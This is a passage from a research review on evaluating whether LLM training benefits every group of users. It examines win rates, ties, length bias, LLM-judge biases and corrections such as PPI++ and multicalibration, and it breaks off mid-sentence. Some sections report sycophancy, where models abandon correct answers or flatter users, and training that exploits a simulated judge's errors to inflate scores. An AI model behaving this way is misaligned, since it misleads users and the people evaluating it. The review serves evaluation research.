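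A claim of Pareto improvement depends only on the direction of each group's change, not on how the sizes of the changes compare across groups. But finding that direction requires adding up the gains and losses within the group, and a win rate counts wins without measuring their size. A group's win rate and its net change can easily point in opposite directions, as they did for the majority in SharedRep's movie-review results.

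### Ties and percentages

Researchers can count a tie as half a win, drop it, or treat it as a failure to win. With invented results for one group on 100 prompts, each rule gives a different verdict:

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Ties count as half | Ties dropped | Ties count as non-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 10 | 40 | 55% | 56% | 50% |
| New model | 30 | 50 | 20 | 55% | 60% | 30% |

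The group is unaffected under the first rule, gains 4 points under the second and loses 20 under the third.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three datasets in which users compared answers from two anonymous models, and 30–40% of the votes were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that the models are equally good. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by about 0.5–3%. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but had little to do with how close the models' ratings were.

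A group that asks easier questions will probably have more ties. If ties count as half a win and make up 40% of the results, a 10-point fall in the share of non-tied comparisons that a model wins lowers its win rate by 6 points. The same decline would therefore look smaller for that group than for a group with few ties.

A tie also doesn't show whether both answers were good or both were bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where voters can answer that both models are bad. They included only models that stayed the same. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet the stronger model's share of decisive votes was flat in 2024, when most of the voting took place. Chen and colleagues conclude that voters' standards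 rose. A group's win rate can therefore hold steady while its members find more of the answers unacceptable.

Relative percentages also cause confusion. The 33% gain that Chakraborty and colleagues reported for MaxMin-RLHF was an increase in the PhD group's wins, but the same 15-point change was also a 27% decrease in that group's losses. Relative percentages confuse most when one group starts with a low win rate and another with a high one. If a minority goes from 10% to 15% and a majority from 90% to 85%, the minority has gained 50% and the majority has lost less than 6%. Yet both win rates moved by 5 points, and under the Bradley-Terry model the two changes in reward are the same size.

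### Controlling for the length of answers

LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) showed this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo was both judge and opponent. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

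Their remedy is to estimate how the judge would have voted if both answers had been the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(ΔL/s) + ψγ_x)

- θ is the model's overall advantage over the opponent.
- ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less and less.
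- γ_x is the difficulty of prompt x for the opponent, and ψ is how strongly that difficulty affects this model's chance of winning.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" sets the length term in its regression to zero and averages the predicted win probabilities over all the prompts. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when it was prompted to be concise to 51.6% when it was prompted to be detailed.

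In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied the same regression to 20 models and found that it raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with human votes from 81% to 95%. But their human ranking was also adjusted for style, which gave length control an advantage.

The length correction can also create a false gain. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

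For some groups, length is part of quality. One of the MaxMin-RLHF groups wanted concise answers and the other wanted very informative ones. Correcting for length would remove part of the benefit each group asked for. A regression that pooled the two groups would be even less suitable, because longer answers help with one group and hurt with the other. Researchers can fit the regression separately for each group and report win rates with and without the correction. If a gain disappears after the correction, they still have to find out whether the group wanted longer answers.

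### Rankings that change with the opponent

Comparing two models through a shared opponent works only if preferences are roughly transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Xu and colleagues tested for transitivity using the AlpacaEval prompts and two judges from 2023, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each judge compared each pair of answers four times, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results.

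On individual prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among three models were inconsistent 4.0% of the time when the models differed greatly in quality, and 8.5% of the time when all three were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were inconsistent 21–23% of the time. Most of these cases involved near-ties, such as A beating B while both tied with C. When Xu and colleagues stopped counting near-ties as ties, the highest rate for either judge was 2.9%.

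GPT-4 Turbo then compared all 190 pairs of the 20 models. In the resulting matrix, each column contains every model's win rate against one opponent and so gives a ranking. The models' overall win rates contained no cycles, but the rankings still disagreed. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in every column, and any two columns agreed on an average of 61% of the ranks. The disagreement was less serious than it sounds, because models of almost equal quality can easily swap places. Three of the 20 were within one Elo point of each other, and one point changes the expected win rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

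The win rates also differed from what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were even against each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the model, GPT-4 Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. With 805 prompts, the 4-point gap could be partly chance. It could also occur with a perfectly consistent judge, because two models can be even overall but good at different things, and a third model may be weak where only one of them is strong.

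This matters for claims about groups. Suppose a group's prompts come in three equally common types, and the judge ranks the answers consistently within each type:

| Prompt type | Best answer | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New model | Baseline | Opponent |
| 2 | Baseline | Opponent | New model |
| 3 | Opponent | New model | Baseline |

The new model beats the baseline on types 1 and 3, for a win rate of 67%. But the baseline beats the third model 67% of the time, while the new model beats it only 33% of the time. The group appears to gain when the new model is compared directly with the baseline, and to lose a great deal when both are compared with the third model. Researchers could make the same change look good or bad for a chosen group by using a different opponent for each claim.

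Some more recent judges are also inconsistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested judges on long answers to questions, found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. According to the literature review in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), such inconsistency is common, varies with the model and the task, and is worse in weaker judges.

### What fitted ratings repair

Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model competes against every other. They then fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the results. It assumes that model i beats model j with probability σ(β_i − β_j), and fitting it finds the ratings β that best explain the results. With length control, this method raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. Without length control, the correlation rose from 81.4% to 85.4%, so the tournament made much less difference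 than length control did. *Who can we trust?* (2026) also reports that fitted ratings mostly agreed with human ratings of summaries better than simple averages of the judge's probabilities did.

Ratings do not depend on a single opponent, and they undo the compression of win rates near 0% and 100%. Most of the information comes from contests between evenly matched models. Ratings require many more comparisons, though Xu and colleagues got nearly identical results by matching each new model mainly with opponents of similar strength.

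To make a claim about groups, researchers would need a separate set of ratings for each group. Adding a constant to all the ratings in a set changes none of the predictions, so a rating of 2 in one group can't be compared with a rating of 2 in another. Within each group, the difference between the new model and the baseline is still meaningful.

But the ratings still depend on which models enter the tournament and don't reflect the size of each win. They also place the models on a single scale even when no single scale fits. In the example with three types of prompt, each model beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin, so all three receive equal ratings. The group has gained according to the direct comparison, lost according to the comparison with the third model, and stayed the same according to the ratings. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which proposes a way to filter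 out cycles as noise, acknowledges that some cycles are genuine, because one answer may be more accurate and another more creative. Reporting each group's direct result alongside the ratings would at least make such conflicts visible.

### Outcomes outside the metric

Even a perfect measure of one outcome can miss changes in others. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026; not the PAFO team) trained language models to express the opinions of particular groups. They checked whether the training also affected sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

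They used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 13 groups of Americans, defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. For each group and model, they tried three methods, giving 156 combinations:

- **Prompting** adds a line that names the user's group.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate replies that argue for the group's most common answers to survey questions.
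- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains the model to prefer those replies to replies that argue for other answers.

The survey answers came from the Pew Research Center. Opinion match is the share of about 265 held-out questions on which the model's preferred answer was also the group's most common one. The table gives average opinion match before and after DPO for the groups with the largest and smallest gains in each category. The last column gives the difference between their gains in percentage points, with a 95% interval.

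| Category | Largest gain | Smallest gain | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Democrats, 40.5% → 53.4% | Republicans, 34.9% → 41.7% | 6.1 (1.3 to 11.4) |
| Gender | Women, 39.0% → 48.2% | Men, 40.8% → 43.6% | 6.3 (2.5 to 9.9) |
| Marital status | Never married, 40.3% → 49.1% | Married or partnered, 40.0% → 44.9% | 3.6 (0.1 to 6.7) |
| Income | Low, 40.5% → 49.4% | High, 39.8% → 46.2% | 2.4 (−2.3 to 6.1) |
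| Education | College graduates, 40.1% → 47.8% | High school or less, 39.1% → 45.5% | 1.2 (−3.4 to 5.9) |

On this measure, DPO was a Pareto improvement over the untrained models. Opinion match rose for every group on all four models, though the smallest rise was only about two questions. This was easier than it would be with a shared model, because each group got its own trained version and didn't have to compete with the others. Even so, prompting failed the same test, because naming the group lowered opinion match for 11 of the 13 groups on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B.

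The gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened in all five categories. The intervals for the difference in gains exclude zero for politics, gender and marital status. The gender result supports a larger gain for women more strongly than it supports a wider gap, because men started 1.8 points ahead and finished 4.6 points behind. The intervals reflect only uncertainty from the choice of questions. Zhao and colleagues trained each version once, so they couldn't measure variation between training runs.

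The evaluation measured sycophancy in seven ways. Some tests checked whether models gave up correct answers when a user suggested a wrong one or asked whether they were sure. Others used Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An LLM judge rated how warmly the model affirmed the poster, how much it hedged and how far it accepted the poster's version of events. The test prompts never named a group, and the trained models received no description of the user.

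The side effects of DPO differed between groups. For all four models, versions trained on Democrats' answers abandoned fewer correct answers when challenged than the untrained models did. Versions trained on Republicans' answers showed no such improvement. The Democratic versions switched from a right answer to a wrong one on about 10% of questions, and the Republican versions on about 13%. The Republican versions also became less affirming toward the Reddit authors for all four models, while the Democratic versions became more affirming for three.

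Three of the seven measures differed significantly between groups at the 5% level: affirmation, switching from right to wrong answers, and the overall loss of accuracy under challenge. Only the switching result would remain significant after a correction for testing seven measures. Averaging the seven measures hid much of the change because some rose while others fell. In nine of the 52 DPO versions, the average barely moved even though at least one measure shifted by more than a standard deviation.

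A gain for every group on one measure therefore doesn't show that every group is better off overall. Suppose a change raises opinion match by 10 points for each of two groups but makes the model abandon correct answers on 8% more of their questions. If the first group cares equally about both, it gains 10 − 8 = 2. If the second cares twice as much about correct answers, it loses 16 − 10 = 6.

The only way to avoid choosing these weights is to show that no group did worse on any outcome that matters to it. Researchers would have to list the outcomes in advance and run a non-inferiority test for every group on each one. If a classifier's users rely on its explanations as well as its accuracy, for example, the tests would have to cover explanation quality too. With 13 groups, opinion match and seven measures of sycophancy, that would be 104 comparisons for each model and method. Researchers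 would also have to decide which changes count as losses. Zhao and colleagues consider one direction clearly worse on only three of their seven sycophancy measures. A model that affirms people less may be less flattering, or it may have learned a group's views about who was in the wrong.

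## How the judge shapes each group's score

When an LLM judge decides each comparison, a group's win rate reflects the judge's mistakes as well as the group's preferences. These mistakes can hide a loss. They can also raise every group's score at once, which looks exactly like a Pareto improvement.

### How a judge's errors change a win rate

Suppose a group truly prefers the new model's answer on a share w of prompts and the opponent's answer on the rest. Let a be the probability that the judge agrees with the group when the group prefers the new model, and b the probability that it agrees when the group prefers the opponent. The judge credits the new model with the real wins it recognizes and the real losses it gets wrong, so

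measured win rate = wa + (1 − w)(1 − b).

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives this formula for judges that mark answers right or wrong and notes that it also holds for win rates. It can be rearranged as (1 − b) + w(a + b − 1). The quantity a + b − 1, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If the error rates stay the same, the change in the measured win rate is J times the change in the true one.

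If a and b are both 0.6, J is only 0.2. When the group's true win rate falls from 50% to 40%, the measured one falls from 50% to 48%, so a 10-point loss looks like a 2-point loss. Detecting a 2-point fall takes about 25 times as many prompts as detecting a 10-point one. A non-inferiority test also becomes much too lenient, because a 5-point margin on the measured win rate allows a true loss of 25 points.

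If the judge is better at recognizing wins than losses, a model that is only as good as its opponent can appear better. For example, if the model truly wins half of its comparisons, and the judge recognizes 70% of those wins but only 50% of the losses, the measured win rate is 60%. Correctly recognized wins make up 35 percentage points of that, and losses mistaken for wins make up the other 25.

A bias like this matters less when researchers compare two models' win rates against the same opponent. If the error rates are the same for both models, the 1 − b term cancels and the measured difference is J times the true one. The measured difference is too small, but it has the right sign if J is positive.

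This protection disappears when the error rates differ between models. Suppose the judge agrees with the group 75% of the time in both directions (a = b = 0.75) when it compares the baseline with the opponent. The new model writes longer answers, and the judge is biased toward length, so a rises to 0.85 and b falls to 0.65. If the group's true win rate falls from 50% under the baseline to 45% under the new model, the measured win rate rises from 50% to 57.5%. J is 0.5 for both models, so checking J alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

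When the judge's error rates differ between groups, losses are easiest to miss in the group whose preferences it predicts worst. If J is 0.8 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, a true 10-point loss looks like 8 points for the majority and 2 for the minority.

On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, Fiedler found that Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two LLM judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so each result would have looked conclusive. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

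### Twelve biases and their net effect

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench to measure how easily irrelevant features change a judge's verdict. It covers 12 types of bias:

- Seven concern how an answer is written: its length, appeals to authority, attractive formatting, confident tone, agreement with the user, emotional tone and concrete detail.
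- Two concern the surrounding text. One test adds a claim that most people prefer a particular answer. The other inserts a phrase such as "let me think about it" between the answers, so that the second looks like a correction of the first.
- One concerns the order of the answers.
- Two concern a statement of gender or race in an answer.

Zhou and colleagues started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. To test for biases about writing, they had a language model rewrite each pair so that the worse answer had an attractive feature that the better one lacked. To test for gender and race bias, they added a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the better answer. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

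Across 18 judges, the newest from 2025, the share ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge. Good accuracy on the original pairs didn't guarantee resistance to bias. Two reward models were each right about 83% of the time, but the added features overturned 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

These percentages overstate the net effect for the better judges, because some wrong verdicts also became right. On 4,504 pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points, compared with 20 for Prometheus.

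The race test had its largest effect on reward models. Opening the better answer with a statement of race reversed between 18% and 55% of their correct verdicts. Some of these reversals may have occurred because the statement was irrelevant, regardless of which identity it mentioned.

Biases also differ between judges, so a change in writing style can raise scores from one judge and lower them from another. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models tended to prefer the longer answer, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one.

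Soumik also tested whether judges prefer formatted text (with headings, bullet points and bold type) to plain prose with the same content. On 30 such pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o was close at 53%, but the other four judges chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time. A training method that only added formatting could therefore raise every group's win rate, whether or not the group's members cared about formatting.

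The two studies tested the effect of answer order differently. Soumik found almost no preference for the first answer when both answers were identical, while in JudgeBiasBench, swapping the order overturned between 8% and 53% of correct verdicts. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a judge can easily call two identical answers a tie and still be swayed by order when the answers differ.

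### Do judges prefer their own answers?

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as a judge's extra tendency to favor its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior one from another model.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) controlled for quality by having different judges rank the same answers. Eight recent models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the authorship hidden. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges ranked them, by an average of 1.22 positions.

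The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures don't rank the judges fairly. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of 0.97, and the other judges already placed its answers at about 2.0 on average, so its bias could hardly have been larger.

Hiding the authors' names is not an effective remedy for bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the average bias fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. The judges are probably responding to a familiar style or a shared idea of what makes an answer good. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't yet show which judges' rankings are closest to expert opinion.

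Other evidence is less consistent. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the scores ten judges gave their own answers with the scores they gave others' answers. Three judges scored their own answers significantly higher and two scored them significantly lower, and the apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for other differences.

A judge's self-preference matters for a claim about groups when the tested model is related to the judge and the opponent isn't. The tested model's score could then rise for every group, because the same bias affects all of the groups' scores.

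### Examples in the judge's prompt

Researchers often show a judge a few worked examples before it starts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether the verdicts in those examples influence the judge's own. They took a fixed set of answers to questions about videos and had Llama 3.1 8B accept or reject each one after seeing four examples.

Human reviewers accepted 56.5% of 200 answers from one dataset. The table gives the judge's results on the same answers. The last three columns are calculated from Ahmad and colleagues' error counts. Here, a is the share of acceptable answers that the judge accepted, and b is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejected.

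| Verdicts in the four examples | Judge accepted | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (first set) | 55.5% | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (second set) | 55.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Examples skewed toward acceptance made the judge far too lenient, but examples equally skewed toward rejection didn't make it too strict. The pattern was the same on a second dataset, where the lenient judge accepted 83.0% of answers and the reviewers accepted 63.5%. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans toward acceptance, so examples skewed toward rejection only cancel that tendency.

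The evidence for the large jump comes from a single set of examples, which also had a different mix of question types. In a separate test with one example instead of four, accepting examples again produced higher scores than rejecting ones, by 5 and 7 points on the two datasets.

A judge's overall acceptance rate can hide its errors. On the first balanced set, the judge accepted almost the same share of answers as the reviewers did, but only because 40 false acceptances nearly canceled 42 false rejections. With a J of 0.17, a true 10-point change would appear as less than 2 points in the judge's scores. If researchers write a separate prompt for each group, differences between the prompts' examples could also create differences between the groups' scores.

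### An audit of three candidate judges

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models were equally helpful with requests to argue for and against political positions. It compared three judges on the same 2,419 pairs of answers before choosing one. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2% even-handed.

The third candidate was Cohere's Command-A. Its scores for how often a model refused requests were negatively correlated with the other judges' scores, apparently because it applied the scale in reverse. It also rated its own pairs even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges. Neither of the others showed a clear bias toward its own answers.

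Command-A and GPT-5.4 mini agreed with each other on even-handedness much more than either agreed with Gemini, but Amayuelas and colleagues rejected both as judges. They had checked by hand 12 of the 258 pairs in which Gemini rated a model as more helpful to the supporting side and GPT-5.4 mini rated it as equally helpful to both, and they agreed with Gemini on 11.

Scores from all three judges showed the same topics as worst and the same side as favored. A broad pattern can therefore hold across judges even if the percentages change, but whether any group lost often depends on a few percentage points.

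### Judges asked to speak for a group

Persona-conditioned judges are supposed to make fewer errors about the group they represent. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this by comparing judges' ratings with those of real people. It used 23 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to predict text, and 12 were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests.

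The models rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails on five-point scales. The human data covered 7,210 texts and 971 annotators, whose gender, age, race and education were known. Occhipinti and colleagues report 43,402 human judgments in total, but their figures for the three tasks add up to 47,740.

They compared the full distribution of ratings, because an average can conceal disagreement. For a judge's distribution p and a group's distribution q, the distance is

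EMD(p, q) = the sum over k = 1 to 4 of |P_k − Q_k|,

where P_k and Q_k are the shares of ratings at or below point k. This "earth mover's distance" is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. The alignment score is s = 1 − EMD/4, so a perfect match scores 1 and opposite extremes score 0.

For example, four men and four women rated how offensive they found a comment about laws restricting what women can do with their bodies. Two men chose the second-lowest level and two chose the middle. Two women chose the lowest level, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups had the same average, but the women's ratings were more spread out. Without a profile, Llama 70B scored 0.76 for the men and 0.64 for the women. It scored 0.91 for the men when told to answer as a man, and 0.67 for the women when told to answer as a woman.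 Both profiles helped here, but the men's score rose much more.

On average, judges with no profile matched White annotators better than Black annotators, by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.089 corresponds to moving about a third of the probability by one point on the scale. Part of the gap may come from differences in the number of annotators, because the gap shrank when Occhipinti and colleagues matched those numbers. Across the three tasks combined, every model matched college-educated annotators best. The models matched men and women about equally well.

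Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind researchers normally use as judges, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. The average effect was close to zero, but it differed between groups. Profiles moved these judges closer to White annotators, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education or less. They moved the judges further from Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees.

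The education results don't fit a simple division between majority and minority groups. Occhipinti and colleagues use "minority" to mean groups that known model biases disadvantage, so the term includes women.

Black annotators had the largest loss in alignment, at 0.033 over all tasks and 0.074 on offensiveness. Profiles that combined two attributes didn't prevent such losses. On offensiveness, telling a judge to answer as a Black woman lowered its alignment with Black women by 0.087. Larger models matched people better overall, but a profile was no more likely to help them than to help smaller models.

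The table compares each group's real difference from the average annotator with the change the profile produced in instruction-tuned judges' ratings. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Group | Group's real difference | Change after adding the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness | White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
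| Intimacy | Black | +0.048 | +0.030 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The judges exaggerated how much more offensive Black annotators found the comments, and raised their ratings for women although women's own ratings were about average. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a judge's ratings, the more its alignment fell (correlation −0.93).

The harm was much weaker on the other tasks. On intimacy, only Black annotators had a reliable loss (0.018), and on politeness no minority profile made alignment worse. But the politeness result isn't good evidence that the judges understood the groups. The judges' average rating started at 0.38, far below the human average of 0.58, so almost any increase improved alignment. Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed.

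Rating a text is also different from comparing two answers. If a profile adds 0.08 to the offensiveness rating of both answers, the judge's choice between them may not change. But if the profile makes the judge give more weight to offensiveness than to helpfulness, the choice could change on many prompts. The study covers English texts from one data collection, and its models are smaller than the leading commercial judges. Its results are a good reason to test a persona-conditioned judge against members of the group, but researchers can't use them to estimate how large the error in a win rate will be.

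### When one model is both the group and the judge

The risk is greater when the same model simulates a group's preferences for training and then judges the trained model's outputs, as GPT-4 did in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment. Training can exploit the simulation's mistakes, and the judge will score the resulting outputs as successes.

Suppose a simulated user matches the real group on 70% of prompts and gets its preferences backwards on the other 30%, because it relies on a stereotype. Before training, the model ties with the opponent on both sets of prompts. Training on the simulated choices then raises its simulated win rate to 60% where the simulation is right and 80% where it is wrong. A stereotype may be easier to satisfy than a real preference. The win rates are now

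simulated: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% = 66%

real: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%.

The judge's scores show a 16-point gain, but the group is 2 points worse off. The judge's rate of agreement with the group wouldn't reveal this, because it is 70% both before and after training. Before training, a and b were both 0.70. Afterward, a is 0.88 and b is 0.54, so the judge's errors now favor the trained model.

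Switching to a different judge model helps only if the new one makes different mistakes. Occhipinti and colleagues' 23 models, from five families, all matched college-educated annotators best, which suggests that different models often share errors.

A circular experiment can still show that a training method reconciles conflicting preferences, because the simulated users' preferences really do conflict, but it can't show that any group of people benefited. In their survey, Wu and Bodhwani similarly don't treat an invented persona as a measured population. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 had both a clear goal for representing disagreement and a reference based on human data. Many of the others had different aims, such as serving individual users.

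### Correcting scores with labels from each group

The most direct remedy is to ask members of each group to compare the answers. Researchers can use these comparisons alone or to correct an LLM judge's scores on a much larger set of prompts.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that solves the error formula for w:

corrected win rate = (measured win rate + b − 1)/(a + b − 1).

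Researchers estimate a and b from a sample of the comparisons that people have labeled. Dividing by J magnifies errors when J is small. When J is 0.2, any error in the measured win rate becomes five times as large, and errors in a and b also have a large effect.

The labels used to correct a group's score have to come from that group. Suppose a judge agrees with the majority 85% of the time and with the minority 60% of the time, and the labeled sample has ten majority members for every minority member. The pooled agreement is about 83%, which gives a J of 0.65. If the minority's measured win rate falls by 2 points, the correction gives an estimated loss of about 3 points, although the true loss is 10.

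Using one model's error rates to correct another's scores can be just as misleading. In Fiedler's biology example, this correction increased the false deficits from 12.7 and 11.5 points to 33.0 and 21.8.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) covers an alternative called prediction-powered inference, which doesn't divide by J. Researchers take the judge's win rate on all the prompts and subtract the difference between the judge's and the human win rates on the labeled sample. If the judge's win rate is 58% on all the prompts and 60% on the labeled sample, where the human win rate is 51%, the corrected win rate is 58 − (60 − 51), or 49%.

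This estimate is unbiased if the labeled comparisons are a random sample, but a poor judge adds noise. When the true win rate is near 50% and the judge errs equally often in both directions, the basic version is more precise than the human labels alone only if the judge agrees with people more than 75% of the time. A refined version, PPI++, gives a poor judge less weight, so in large samples it shouldn't be less precise than the human labels alone.

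Even so, a judge saves fewer labels than researchers might hope. Showing that a group lost less than 5 points takes about 1,240 labeled prompts per model without a judge. The table shows how many it would take with PPI++ under the same assumptions, if the judge could also score an unlimited number of unlabeled prompts.

| Judge's agreement with the group | Human labels per model |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1,190 |
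| 70% | 1,040 |
| 80% | 790 |
| 90% | 450 |

Savings are smallest for groups whose preferences the judge predicts badly, and researchers need a separate set of labels for every group and model.

In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points, nearly three times the true difference. It did better in mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate. The judges' raw marks put Gemma 3 about 4 points behind, and PPI++ reduced that gap to less than 1 point.

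Human labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that researchers who treat labels as the truth are measuring only how often the judge agrees with the annotators. If the annotators' error rates are known and their errors are unrelated to the judge's, researchers can correct for both sets of errors. It is doubtful that the errors are unrelated if annotators and judges both favor long or confident answers. If outsiders label answers on a minority's behalf, the correction will move the score closer to the outsiders' preferences.

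### Panels and changes to the prompt

Using several judges reduces errors that are particular to one of them. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time.

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels that include models from different developers, which should dilute any one model's preference for its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also keeps judges from scoring their own answers, to study preferences for models from the same family separately. Neither precaution removes a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for formatting. In the audit by Amayuelas and colleagues, a majority vote would often have agreed with the two judges they rejected.

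Better instructions can bring a judge closer to human preferences. Soumik had judges compare each pair twice, with the order reversed, and write out their reasoning and scores on several criteria before each verdict. Conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Agreement rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the improvements for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro weren't significant. The best combination still agreed with people only 71% of the time. Those people were general annotators, so agreement with any particular group could be lower.

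### Multicalibration

Some judges give a confidence level with each verdict. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often people agree with it. For example, among the pairs where it gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that answer 70% of the time. A judge can be calibrated overall but too confident for one group and not confident enough for another. A multicalibrated judge is approximately calibrated at every confidence level within each of many groups.

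Calibration within a group is useful for win rates because it makes the judge's average confidence accurate for that group. If the judge's confidence that the group prefers the new model averages 48%, the group's true win rate is also about 48%, even if it is often wrong about individual prompts.

*A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) introduces CaLLM, a method that multicalibrates an existing judge without retraining it. CaLLM converts both answers into lists of numbers that represent their content and style, and takes the difference between the lists. An algorithm uses this difference, the judge's original confidence and a set of human choices to search for types of comparison on which the judge is consistently wrong, and adjusts the judge's confidence. Researchers can also tell the algorithm which types to check.

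Across five datasets, CaLLM had the lowest calibration error in 11 of 14 dataset-bias combinations. The median reduction was 64% for biases related to order, 60% for length and 46% for answers from the judge's own model family. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Specifying the types of comparison reduced the errors further, by an average of 32% for length.

The groups in these tests are types of comparison, such as pairs in which the first answer is longer, not groups of people. To use the method for a claim about people, researchers would need to know which group each annotator belongs to and include it as an input. Otherwise the judge would give the same confidence for two groups that prefer different answers. They would also have to calibrate the judge for each model's answers within each group, because a new model's style could introduce errors that weren't in the earlier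 data.

Small groups remain a problem. As with MaxMin-RLHF's separate reward models, the theoretical upper bound on the remaining error is about ten times as high for a group that supplies 1% of the data as for everyone together. Even when CaLLM was given the types of comparison to check, its remaining order-related error was 12.5% on the smallest dataset (709 comparisons) and 2.6% on the largest (73,900). A group that supplied 1% of the largest dataset would have about 740 comparisons, roughly as many as the whole of the smallest.

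## How drawing the groups differently changes the result

Suppose a new model raises the average score of a group of 1,000 people by 0.4 points. Everyone in the group may have gained a little. But the same average would result if 800 people gained 3 points each and 200 lost 10 points each, because

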